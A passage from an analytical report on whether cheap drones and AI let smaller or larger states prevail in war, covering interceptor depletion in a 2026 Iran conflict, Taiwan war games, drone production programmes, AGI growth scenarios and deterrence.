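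The United States had used roughly 1,500 Patriot interceptors by late July. About half of the 600 produced each year go to allies. Replacing those used will take five years if the United States keeps 300 a year, or two and a half if it keeps all 600. Defense News (2026) reported that in July the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots through fiscal 2032, which should shorten the wait once new production lines open. THAAD will take longer to recover, because deliveries stopped in August 2023 and will resume only by April 2027.

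Ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones, used up most of the Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Drones added to the strain by keeping radars, aircraft and crews busy, and they may have used up some Gulf interceptors. The claim that cheap drones exhausted America's costly interceptors is therefore only partly true.

### Cheap interceptors and a copied drone

The United States had several cheaper ways to shoot down drones, but too few of each. One is a helicopter rocket with a laser seeker. Coyote and Roadrunner are interceptor drones that crash into their targets, much like those Ukraine uses against Shaheds. According to CSIS, the Pentagon began work on such defences about a decade ago but moved slowly until the war in Ukraine showed how much it needed them.

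More cheap interceptors would have saved money and air-to-air missiles. They would have done little to preserve the American stock of Patriot missiles, since none of them can stop a ballistic missile. Faster drones may also escape them. Iran used jet-powered drones in this war, along with some steered through fibre-optic cables.

The United States also copied Iran's most successful drone, the Shahed-136. Its version, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), costs $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. Small FPV drones like those in Ukraine were of no use for these strikes because they fly only about 20 miles.

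The United States could buy 74 LUCAS drones for the price of one JASSM. Each drone has a 40-pound warhead, so together they would carry almost 3,000 pounds, compared with the JASSM's 1,000. The drones could do far more damage for the money to radars, parked aircraft or fuel tanks, if enough got through. But 74 small explosions may not destroy a bunker that one large warhead could.

US forces used some LUCAS drones against Iran, but too few to match Iran's salvoes. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon announced agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. Russia had already copied the Shahed. Iran's lead in cheap drones therefore lay in production and practice, and larger states could overcome it once they chose to.

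### Stalemate by December

The coalition destroyed much of Iran's air defence and navy and kept its own aircraft flying throughout, but it did not force Iran to accept a settlement. A memorandum of understanding signed in June did not end the fighting, and the two sides have since exchanged strikes at a lower intensity. On 1 December President Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement. Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to break the American blockade of their ports.

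Iran's missiles and drones may have prevented a larger attack by depleting interceptors. A shortage of them reportedly persuaded Trump to call off such an attack in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon had also moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. If the account of the cancelled attack is right, Iran gained more from depleting the interceptors than from most of the damage its weapons did. CSIS said in November that the United States had enough munitions to renew the war against Iran, but expressed "great concern" about a war with China. That assessment is compatible with the reported shortage, because a president may have enough missiles to fight and still be unwilling to leave bases and allies elsewhere with fewer.

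Iran could also threaten shipping without defeating its opponents' air forces. ABC News reported that a British maritime agency recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December and classified five as attacks. Iran can threaten tankers more easily because those leaving the Gulf must pass through the narrow Strait of Hormuz. The same drones would be much less effective against ships that could take another route.

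Iran's cheap weapons could not stop the bombing or lift the blockade, and its launches fell sharply within a week of its heaviest attacks. The only American fighter reported lost in early December was an F-16, which went down over the strait on 4 December after Iran had launched drones and missiles towards ships and US forces. The US military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

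## A war over Taiwan: factories, distance and stockpiles

Unlike Iran, which had cheap drones but a weak air force, China has modern aircraft, ships and missiles and the world's largest manufacturing industry. Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people, is the smaller advanced state in this case, and China has threatened to take it by force. The United States, which has the leading AI models, might fight on Taiwan's side from bases far away. No such war has happened, so every account of how it would go is a projection from models, war games and other wars.

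### What each side can build

US naval intelligence estimated in 2023 that Chinese shipyards could build more than 200 times as much tonnage as American ones. Most of that capacity is for merchant ships, so the figure exaggerates China's lead in warships. But merchant yards can repair damaged warships, and China would probably use civilian ferries to carry troops. The United States is still well ahead in nuclear submarines and the most advanced fighters, in both numbers and quality, according to Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025).

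China doesn't publish how many missiles it makes. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military put the stock of short- and medium-range ballistic missiles at about 2,200. Firing two interceptors at each would take 4,400, more than five times the number of Patriots the United States had left in July 2026 after fighting Iran. Taiwan and Japan have interceptors of their own, and defenders can ignore missiles that will miss. Even so, China could probably empty the defenders' launchers before its own stock ran out.

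The best measure of China's capacity to make drones is an indirect one, the parts it exports. Ukraine and Russia build many millions of small drones a year from cheap Chinese parts (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). An industry that supplies both sides of that war could presumably supply China's own army, and in a war over Taiwan it could stop supplying anybody else. But a drone that can cross the strait with a useful warhead needs more than small motors and cameras, so these exports are weaker evidence of China's capacity to make long-range weapons.

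Taiwan built about 10,000 drones in 2024 and aims to be able to build 180,000 a year by 2028. One Ukrainian company, SkyFall, makes 123,000 a month, according to its British partner Skycutter (Axios, *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). At that rate, SkyFall would need about six weeks to build what Taiwan hopes to be able to build in a year.

Ukraine can also bring in parts by road and rail from its western neighbours. Taiwan is an island, and the Chinese navy would try to stop every ship heading for it. The drones and parts already on the island when war began would therefore matter more than monthly output, at least until a convoy got through.

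### What the American programmes delivered

The Pentagon started Replicator in 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers. By its deadline, the program had fielded hundreds of systems instead of the promised thousands. The Drone Dominance Program, a separate effort begun in 2025, is much larger. The original plan was to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. In each of four rounds, called Gauntlets, soldiers test competing models and the Pentagon orders from the makers of the best ones. The price was supposed to fall from $5,000 a drone to $2,300.

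A later Pentagon statement gives a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and a final price of about $3,000 each. The goal has shrunk by up to two-fifths, and the expected price has risen by about a third.

Deliveries from the first round were late. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones, but companies had shipped only 2,960 and the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 of those, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Roblin found from the programme's public tracker that the companies had delivered 13,440 out of 22,320 by 25 August. SkyFall could make the whole order in less than six days. The Pentagon had wanted all the drones within four and a half months, but after more than five only three of the eleven companies had finished.

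Roblin blames a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using Chinese components, and factories outside China make too few motors, batteries, sensors and speed controllers. The Pentagon knew this and placed the orders partly to give new suppliers a reason to expand. Drones built from Chinese parts would have arrived sooner, but nobody could rely on building more of them during a war with China. Skycutter and SkyFall redesigned one of their drones without Chinese parts and got the top score in the first round, so parts made elsewhere can perform well enough but are in short supply.

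The drones also have too little range for much of a war over Taiwan. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that all 11 models that flew a long-distance test in the second round reached 15 kilometres. Only 24 percent of the first-round drones had reached 10. The range has improved, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more drones, but the strait is about 145 kilometres wide. Soldiers already on Taiwan could use such drones against landing craft near the beach, but not against ships leaving Chinese ports.

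Some longer-range weapons have gone to the Middle East. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems there in 2026 for about $782 million. Over 24,000 of these were for defence against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones and about 100 were robot boats and submarines. So the total is a poor guide to how many weapons the United States could send against an invasion fleet.

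Hegseth told an Army conference in October that the Pentagon would deal with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and eventually millions. He wants about $50 billion in one-off funding for autonomous systems. This is separate from $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request, of which $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). If the whole $16.9 billion went on LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, it would pay for about 480,000. If Congress approves the money, parts and factories will limit the programme more than funding will. Osburg and colleagues add that the Pentagon must also change its training, doctrine and organisation to use so many drones.

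### How distance shrinks a force

Taiwan is about 90 miles from China, 1,700 from Guam and more than 5,000 from Hawaii. An aircraft that spends most of its day travelling contributes little to the fight. If it flies a distance *d* at speed *v*, stays over the strait for *s* hours and needs *t* hours on the ground between flights, then

sorties per day = 24 / (2*d*/*v* + *s* + *t*).

An aircraft that flies at 500 miles an hour and spends one hour over the strait and four on the ground per sortie can fly about 4.5 sorties a day from a base 90 miles away, or 2 from Guam. The United States would therefore need 2.2 aircraft on Guam to match each Chinese one on the coast, plus tankers to refuel them on the way. A LUCAS drone, with a range of about 500 miles, couldn't reach the strait from Guam. Ships can carry it closer, but they would have to survive there. One LUCAS has already taken off from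 the deck of the USS *Santa Barbara*, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

RAND estimates that China could fly 2.7 times as many sorties as the United States near the Chinese coast and 1.4 times as many farther out. Under the square law, American aircraft would have to be 7.3 times as lethal as Chinese ones to break even near the coast, and about twice as lethal farther out. The 7.3 figure is close to the nine-to-one lead that RAND considers the most quality can achieve against a capable enemy. Under the linear law, American aircraft would have to be only 2.7 and 1.4 times as lethal. The United States would prefer to fight farther out, but an invasion of Taiwan would take place near China.

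Bases closer to Taiwan would help if they survived and their host countries let American aircraft use them. In *Concrete Sky*, Walton and Shugart compare the capacity of military airfields within 1,000 nautical miles of the strait. Excluding Taiwan's airfields, the United States and its allies and partners have about a third of China's capacity. That share falls to a quarter without South Korea, and to 15 percent without the Philippines as well. Decisions by South Korea and the Philippines about access could therefore change the balance of numbers more than any likely purchase of aircraft.

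China can also attack the runways. Taiwan's deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the island could keep "absolute air superiority" over its own skies, but the Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* estimates that China could ground Taiwan's fighters for weeks or months if it used its more advanced missiles and bombs dropped from aircraft. The US Air Force is unlikely to overcome its own dependence on vulnerable fixed bases, according to a study in the journal *International Security* reported by FlightGlobal.

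Weapons that need no runway, including drones launched from trucks, rails or ships, avoid this problem. For using such drones over Taiwan, this is a stronger argument than their price. Robot wingmen that take off from runways have the same problem as crewed jets. Sharp's *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* modelled how such aircraft might operate during an invasion in the early to mid-2030s, and found that their combat potential and supply needs could vary greatly with how commanders use them. For example, planes based near Taiwan fly more often but are within range of more Chinese missiles.

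### What the war games found

CSIS ran the best-known public war game on Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 study, which The Republic of Agora (2023) republished. In the scenario CSIS thought most likely, Chinese troops land but can't build up supplies or move inland. American submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, quickly cripple the fleet that brought them. Taiwan stays autonomous, provided its own army resists.

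The defence in that game relied mainly on costly weapons, so the game is weak evidence for cheap drones. US forces also ran out of these weapons quickly, typically using up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. Defense Priorities accepts that the defenders might win but thinks they could well lose, because China is so close to Taiwan and cares more about the outcome.

Walton and Patt (2026), in *Flipping the Script*, a study for the Hudson Institute, simulated an invasion in about 2035 against four versions of the US Air Force. One follows current plans. Another spends about $100 billion more over a decade on nearly 500 extra aircraft, more weapons and better readiness. A third spends the same extra sum on a redesigned force, and the last makes a smaller redesign without extra money and with about 200 fewer aircraft than planned. The redesign adds anti-ship missiles on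 trucks, very long-range air defence missiles, attack and jamming drones, and better-protected airfields. In the simulation, China needed 322 shiploads ashore to secure its landing:

| Version of the Air Force | Shiploads China landed | Defenders' aircraft lost | Chinese aircraft lost | Airfields fighters could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 380 | 14% | 1% | 45% |
| Nearly 500 more aircraft | 341 | 16% | 1% | 35% |
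| Redesigned, with extra money | 139 | 6% | 22% | 95% |
| Redesigned, no extra money | 205 | 13% | 9% | 75% |

The extra aircraft achieved very little because China destroyed many of them on the ground and still outnumbered the rest in the air. Lanchester's equations count only units that can fight, so the aircraft destroyed on the ground added nothing to the force's strength. The redesigned force won with fewer aircraft than the one that lost.

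The simulation is better evidence for spending on weapons that can survive near China than for spending on drones in particular. Walton and Patt designed the force that won, and they changed the missiles, drones, airfields and bombers together. They rank more fighters, crewed or uncrewed, last among the things to buy. The simulation also doesn't show that cheap weapons beat costly ones, because some of the additions, such as the air defence missiles, may be expensive.

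Drones play a larger part in other wargames. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that in games run by the Air Force, alone and with independent organisations, swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were repeatedly decisive in Taiwan's defence. That result depends on the swarm existing, reaching the strait and staying in contact under jamming, all of which a game can assume. The Center for a New American Security was more cautious in *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), recommending a mix of capable and cheaper drones.

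American commanders have a more limited aim for drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, described a plan to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of robot boats, submarines and aircraft would attack the invasion fleet and hold it up for about a month while other forces arrived. A ship travelling at 20 knots takes three days to reach Taiwan from Guam and nine from Hawaii, and assembling a large force takes much longer. Cheap drones would be worth buying for the delay alone, even if submarines and bombers then sank most of the Chinese ships.

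### Do drones help the defender more?

Large numbers of missiles and drones would probably favour the defender in an invasion of Taiwan. The attacker has to send large ships full of soldiers across open water without cover, while the defender can launch from trucks that then drive away. Ukraine's success in the Black Sea suggests how hard it is for a fleet to operate near a coast defended this way.

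The defender also has a limited number of ships to stop and needn't match China drone for drone. The number of drones required is

ships × hits per ship / (share that gets past the defences × hit rate).

Taiwan and its allies would need 9,000 drones to stop 300 ships if each ship took three hits to stop, half the drones got through and 20 percent of those hit. At the LUCAS price, they would cost $315 million, about as much as four F-35s. If better guidance raised the hit rate to 60 percent, 3,000 drones would be enough. But if Chinese escorts with cheap interceptors let only a tenth of the drones through, the defenders would need 45,000 at the 20 percent hit rate and 15,000 at 60 percent.

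All of these inputs are guesses, and three hits from 40-pound warheads might not stop a big ferry. The calculation still shows why the defender could need thousands of long-range drones rather than millions of short-range ones. The estimated total is also well above the 1,300 attack drones the Pentagon sent to the Middle East this year.

China has drones too, and a weapon like the Shahed has the range to cross the strait. China could wear down Taiwan's defences before any fleet sailed by launching cheap drones every night at the island's radars, power stations and ports, from close to Chinese factories. Taiwan would face the shortage of interceptors that the Gulf states faced in 2026, without their open supply routes.

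A blockade would suit China better still. Drones help the defender most in a short invasion. In a blockade, Chinese ships could stop cargo vessels from farther out and wouldn't have to land anyone, so the defender would have fewer easy targets. Production helps China most in a long siege, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and each month would use up stocks that China could replace and Taiwan could not.

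### Can better AI make up for fewer drones?

Software can raise a drone's hit rate to 100 percent at most, but the number of drones a country can launch has no such limit. If Chinese drones hit 20 percent of the time, perfect software would make each American drone five times as effective as a Chinese one. That could offset a Chinese lead of five to one in drones launched, but not ten to one. If China's hit rate rose to 50 percent, perfect American software could offset a lead of only two to one. China could therefore reduce the value of an American software lead, without catching up, by making its own guidance reasonably good.

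The best AI models are also different from the best drone software. The largest models run in data centres, where they can sort satellite images and help to plan strikes. Once jamming cuts its link, a drone over the strait has to rely on whatever fits in its own computer. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons for this reason. But Russia has already put target recognition on computers costing about $100, and China has far more engineers and chips than Russia.

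An American lead in AI might help more with hiding forces than with striking targets. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's 2026 study of AI and warfare considers software that could direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. No known method can always combine reports from many sensors into one picture quickly, so a clever hider may confuse an enemy that has much more computing power. Truck-mounted launchers on a mountainous island could use this help more easily than ferries in the middle of the strait. China could do the same, for instance by hiding its transports among merchant ships, but they would eventually have to head for a beach.

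Software that protects launchers also has more room to improve results than software that improves accuracy. If China can find and destroy nine launchers out of ten, halving the number it finds would raise the share that survive from 10 percent to 55 percent, a 5.5-fold gain. A drone that already hits 20 percent of the time can become at most five times as accurate.

Better evidence would come from trials that fly the same drones against the same jamming, once with American software and once with the best software China is known to have. War games could also help if their designers varied the quality of the software while keeping the number of weapons fixed, and then did the reverse. Neither would show whether the United States can build enough drones to carry its software. To judge that, analysts would need to track how many drones reach Taiwan and the nearby Japanese and Philippine islands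 each month, counting only those that can cross the strait and are built without Chinese parts. RAND's researchers do not assume that the United States will make the change best.

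## Which states gain: comparing the cases

Only three of the cases below set a smaller advanced state against a larger opponent. Germany had the better fighter aircraft in 1945 and lost, Ukraine has held on with foreign money and parts, and a war over Taiwan hasn't happened. The other three are mainly about whether many cheap weapons beat a few expensive ones.

| Case | Numbers | Quality | What held each side back | Result |
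|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air war over Germany, 1945 | United States | Germany | Germany lacked fuel and pilots; American fighters were slower than the jets | Numbers won |
| Nevada trials, 1977 | F-5s | F-15s and F-14s | F-15 and F-14 pilots had to identify targets by eye; F-5s had only short-range missiles | Nearly even losses in large fights |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Coalition overall, Iraq in some battles | Coalition | Iraqi positions were exposed and had little warning; nothing comparable hampered the coalition | Quality and skill won |
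| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia | Ukraine at times, neither side for long | Ukraine lacks soldiers and money; Russia struggles to replace its losses | Little movement by December 2026 |
| Iran, 2026 | Iran | United States and Israel | Iran lost launchers; the coalition ran low on interceptors | Bombing continued, no settlement |
| Taiwan (projected) | China | United States, in some weapons and in AI models | China must cross the strait; US forces must fight far from home with small stockpiles | Defenders win some simulations and lose others |

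The larger side won in 1945 and 1991 but has not achieved its aims in Ukraine or Iran. Scharre points out in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States did not achieve its objectives in Iran, and that Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 early warning aircraft, and the United States has only 15 of these left.

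Drones are part of the explanation, but so are each side's aims. Russia and the United States needed their opponents to give in, whereas Ukraine and Iran only needed to hold out. Cheap weapons have so far helped weaker states avoid defeat much more than they have helped them win.

### Machines in place of soldiers

Small states often run short of people before anything else, so robots look like a way to match larger states. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) draws attention to middle powers such as Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which are prosperous and technologically advanced but have small or medium-sized populations.

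When machines replace soldiers, however, money starts to matter more than population, which favours states that are rich per person. China has about 60 times Taiwan's population but only about 20 times its output, so the change would help Taiwan. Ukraine is poorer per person than Russia. If each paid for its own machines, Ukraine's disadvantage would grow from four to one in people towards ten to one in money. Ukraine has benefited anyway because its allies paid much of the bill.

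Robots can also lower the minimum number of soldiers that a defence requires. Suppose that holding a 1,000-kilometre front takes 300 soldiers per kilometre, or 300,000 in total. A state that can field 800,000 soldiers can hold it, but a state that can field only 200,000 can't. If robots halve the requirement to 150,000, the smaller state can hold the front too, while the larger state only frees up soldiers for other work.

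Terminal guidance reduces the training that soldiers need. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in February 2025, the *Economist*'s defence editor, Shashank Joshi, said that elite Ukrainian pilots hit with up to 70 to 75 percent of their FPV drones and average pilots with perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance, he said, the rate was above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. His figures came from drone operators and manufacturers, not from controlled trials.

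A small army can use such software to replace lost pilots quickly, but an opponent with plenty of half-trained conscripts gains more from it. This is because the software removes almost all of the advantage that elite pilots have over average ones. Without it, elite pilots hit about four times as often.

Michael Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, thinks Western governments expect far too much from replacing soldiers with machines. When two sides have similar technology and are fighting for survival, he argues, each answers the other's escalation until only large numbers of people can decide the war. He also expects robot armies to keep killing people, because human suffering puts more pressure on a government than wrecked machines do. Forecasts of robot armies have a poor record, and he quotes a British intelligence analyst who predicted in 2017 that the US military would have more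 combat robots than soldiers by 2025.

Michael Ferguson objects to using uncrewed weapons as a reason to cut the number of soldiers, though he does not call the weapons futile. The recent wars support part of his argument. Soldiers still hold the Ukrainian line, and bombing without an invasion has not forced Iran to settle. But if the number of soldiers alone decided wars, Russia would have taken far more of Ukraine. A state probably needs enough soldiers to hold its ground, and beyond that point extra soldiers achieve much less against an enemy with good drones.

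### How fast the technology spreads

Large states now have cheap, accurate weapons too, so small, inventive states have lost that advantage. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, puts the price of Russia's Lancet drone at $30,000 to $35,000, even though its Nvidia modules had to be smuggled in. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent by mid-2024. If that is right, each hit cost about $39,000 to $45,000, often against guns and radars worth millions. Even if the true rate was half as high, Russia had obtained cheap, accurate weapons under sanctions.

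AI models spread even faster than drones. Scharre writes that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months, partly because of *distillation*, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a better one. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, were three months behind the best models overall. A military can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the maker can't cut off access during a war. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the most advanced cyber capabilities of that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

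Computing power spreads much more slowly than models, because a state can copy a model in minutes but must buy or build the chips to run it. If two states have the same model, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies and search ten times as many satellite images. Numbers therefore matter within AI too. CNAS (2026), the think tank where Scharre works, says chip production limits new AI computing capacity.

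The United States has tried to use this constraint against China by banning sales of its most advanced AI chips there. In January 2026, however, it approved Nvidia's H200 for export. No H200s had reached China by April, according to Scharre, who wants the ban restored. Export limits can reduce how many large models China runs for planning and intelligence, but not how many drones it can fit with target recognition.

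Scharre says that AI is levelling the field between Washington and its adversaries, but also that total computing power will determine a country's strength. The second claim would put most small states at a disadvantage. Both can be true if he means different uses of AI. A small state can afford the software that guides a drone, but probably not the data centres that would let it plan a whole campaign as fast as a great power.

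### Do small forces adapt faster?

Ruzic argues that scarcity forces militaries to make good choices. Russia's engineers change the Lancet drone within weeks when soldiers report a problem, whereas a Western weapons programme typically takes five to ten years. Ukraine adapts even faster. Its software developers work close to the front, and civilian donors pay for urgent needs within days. Ruzic doubts that another country could reproduce this system without a comparable war.

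How fast a state adapts seems to depend much more on whether it is at war than on its size, and the cases don't support a general rule that small states adapt faster. Russia is larger than Ukraine but has copied most of its innovations. The Gulf states are small and rich, but they entered the Iran war relying on costly American interceptors. Taiwan has an advanced electronics industry and a strong reason to hurry, yet it has been slow to build drones.

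Large militaries can also move quickly when their leaders insist. Scharre notes that in 2007 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, prioritised vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and the Pentagon fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. Without that pressure, the Pentagon is slow. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that it took more than 40 briefings to Congress to shift 0.05 percent of the defence budget to the first part of Replicator.

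Some analysts think organisation matters more than size or technology. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz thinks established militaries may struggle to reorganise around AI. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. War on the Rocks similarly argues that using an AI capability broadly matters more than fielding the best version first.

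The Pentagon now requires its offices to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, and more than a million of its three million staff have used such models. This is weak evidence of fighting power, because many of them may be using the models to write emails. The Carnegie Endowment expects physical systems such as drones to spread more slowly than software for analysts and commanders.

Adoption explains the Gulf War and the early success of Ukraine's drones fairly well. It explains Germany's defeat in 1945 badly, since Germany was the first to put jets into service. Analysts can also make it fit any result by deciding afterwards that the winner must have adopted the technology better. Ruzic suggests a measure they could check beforehand, the average time a military takes to get an improved version of a weapon to its troops.

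Early adoption does let a small state build up weapons before its rival starts. If it begins *h* months earlier, and the rival then builds *r* times as many each month, the rival's total output catches up after

*h* / (*r* − 1) months.

If a state starts building drones a year before a rival that builds four times as many, its lead lasts only four months after the rival starts. Against Russia's planned production of 1.2 to 1.5 drones for every Ukrainian one, the same head start would last two to five years. Adapting quickly therefore helps a small state far more if it can also keep its production close to its rival's.

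### Numbers, parts and the total bill

If software spreads to everyone, mass producers should win by building more. The war in Ukraine is only a weak test of this, because Russia's planned lead in drones is small and Ukraine is mostly defending. A war in which the attacker launched five accurate drones for each of the defender's would be a much better test, but no recent war has had such a ratio.

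The advantage of a larger economy is clearest in the total cost of drones. At $1,000 each, four million FPV drones cost $4 billion, or about 2 percent of Ukraine's annual output, while Russia's planned 7.3 million would cost less than 0.4 percent of its own. By Scharre's figures, the American economy is 140 times the size of Ukraine's, so Ukraine's four million drones would cost the United States little more than 0.01 percent of its output.

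The United States nevertheless builds far fewer drones than Ukraine. Joshi gave ChinaTalk several reasons besides the American ban on Chinese parts. Ukraine has suspended many peacetime rules, such as those on where factories may handle explosives, and it accepts drones that would fail a Western government's tests. Much of its software industry also now works on the war effort. A large economy therefore does not guarantee mass production, which may take years to develop.

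The shortage of parts outside China favours China more than it favours large states in general, since Russia depends on Chinese components too. A small state could reduce its dependence by stockpiling motors and batteries before a war, but drone designs change so quickly that some of the stock would soon be out of date.

### The advantage of being large and rich

A rich state can buy both cheap and costly weapons and use them together. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that waves of cheap drones wear down an enemy's air defences, so a few advanced missiles can then reach the most important targets more easily. A small state usually has to choose, and if it produces only cheap weapons, it may be unable to destroy a deep bunker or find a submarine.

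AI itself may add to this advantage. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest. According to *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, only the United States and China could realistically secure every layer of the technology, from chips to models, leaving other states to choose only whom to depend on.

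Ukraine has fought well despite depending on foreign supplies, but a small state at war with China or the United States would immediately lose one of its two main suppliers.

Large rich states probably remain the strongest, but they may not gain the most. In 1991 the United States had many guided weapons and Iraq had almost none. Today Iran can hit American bases hundreds of miles away. The United States is still far stronger than Iran, but its lead gives it less of an advantage than it did in 1991.

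### If one side's AI runs the factories

So far AI has mostly improved weapons that people design and build. A much more capable AI could also design and build them, and then a lead in quality would become a lead in quantity. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robots would then take over physical labour, so the number of workers would no longer limit production, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The leader could invest the extra output in more chips and robots, which would speed up growth again.

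Such growth could make a state's starting size matter much less. If one state's output grows at a rate *g* and its rival's at a rate *k*, the ratio between them changes each year by a factor of

(1 + *g*) / (1 + *k*).

If AI let a state with a quarter of its rival's output grow 30 percent a year while the rival grew 3 percent, it would catch up in about six years. But if the rival obtained the same AI after three years and then grew just as fast, the smaller state would stay at half the rival's output. The smaller state's gain therefore depends on how long it can keep the technology to itself, and at present leads in AI last months.

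Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores how a leading country could come to control over 99 percent of world output without fighting anyone, though he calls the ideas speculative. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A reader commenting on the piece thinks even a small nation could reach that share of output if it had a head start of months or years and faced no attack or severe trade embargo. A small country would find the embargo condition hard to meet, since it would have to import most of its chips, metals and machine tools.

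*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), tests such arguments with a model of two economies. One gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model tracks gaps in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Across thousands of runs with different assumptions, the gap between the two economies eventually closed in about a fifth. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

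These shares depend on the values Sytsma assumed, so they are not probabilities. In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up further improvement in AI. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62 percent of all runs. In this model, a positive value always makes the gap grow. A reader who doubts that AI can improve itself this way would expect far fewer runaway leads.

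The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, and it leaves out alliances. Sytsma says that a hundredfold lead in income would not necessarily bring military dominance, because that would depend on deterrence and political choices.

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, also from RAND, drew on 26 interviews to write eight scenarios. In "The New '90s", American companies and their government build AGI together. Rivals are more than a year behind in AI and years behind in using it, and the United States becomes dominant. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains by spreading AI through its economy and replacing low-skilled workers with industrial robots. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up roughly equal. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that companies and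 armed groups have it too, and governments everywhere lose power.

These futures differ mainly in how expensive AGI is to build and how well its owners can keep it from others. Large states gain if it is expensive and hard to copy, but even they may lose control if it is cheap. No small state overtakes a larger neighbour in any of the eight futures, but this is not evidence against it, because the researchers sorted the outcomes by what happened to the United States and its adversaries. They also leave open whether a country that copies quickly would gain about as much as the leader.

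Horowitz doubts that AGI would transform war at once. He told ChinaTalk that AI may keep improving without any single moment when one side has AGI and the other has nothing. AGI equivalent to ten thousand tireless Einsteins might produce better batteries or materials that are harder for radar to detect, but nobody can say beforehand which would come first. The military would also still have to turn a company's laboratory breakthrough into equipment. He worries that American firms will lead in AI while China's military puts it to use sooner.

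Joshi was more concerned about firepower. He said that even if software can find every enemy soldier, an army needs enough weapons to keep hitting them week after week. He added that Britain's air force did not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspected that militaries were underestimating AI, but thought they could be right about the date because aircraft take so long to design and build. AI has advanced a great deal since that interview, which weakens doubts about what it can invent more than doubts about how quickly its inventions can be built.

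AI that runs factories would address Joshi's concern directly, but at first it would mostly improve the industry a state already has. If it tripled the output of American shipyards and did nothing for China's, Chinese yards could still build more than 60 times as much tonnage. To close such a gap, the United States would need AI that builds new factories quickly. A new chip factory now takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, according to the estimates Sytsma uses.

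## Would the change make deterrence more or less stable?

A state deters an attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Cheap, accurate weapons probably make invasions easier to deter, because an invader has to gather troops and ships where the defender can see them. But in a crisis the same weapons may tempt either side to fire first, especially if AI makes missile launchers easy to find.

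### Denial, punishment and striking first

Suppose that an attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding, that success is worth *V*, and that the war will cost *C*. Attacking pays if

*p* × *V* > *C*.

*Deterrence by denial* lowers *p*, the attacker's chance of winning, because the defender shows it can stop the attack. *Deterrence by punishment* raises *C*, the attacker's cost, because the defender threatens to hurt the attacker in return, for example by bombing its ports. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, at a cost of 30, expects to gain 30. If the defender cuts that chance to 20 percent, or adds 40 to the cost, the attacker expects to lose 10 instead.

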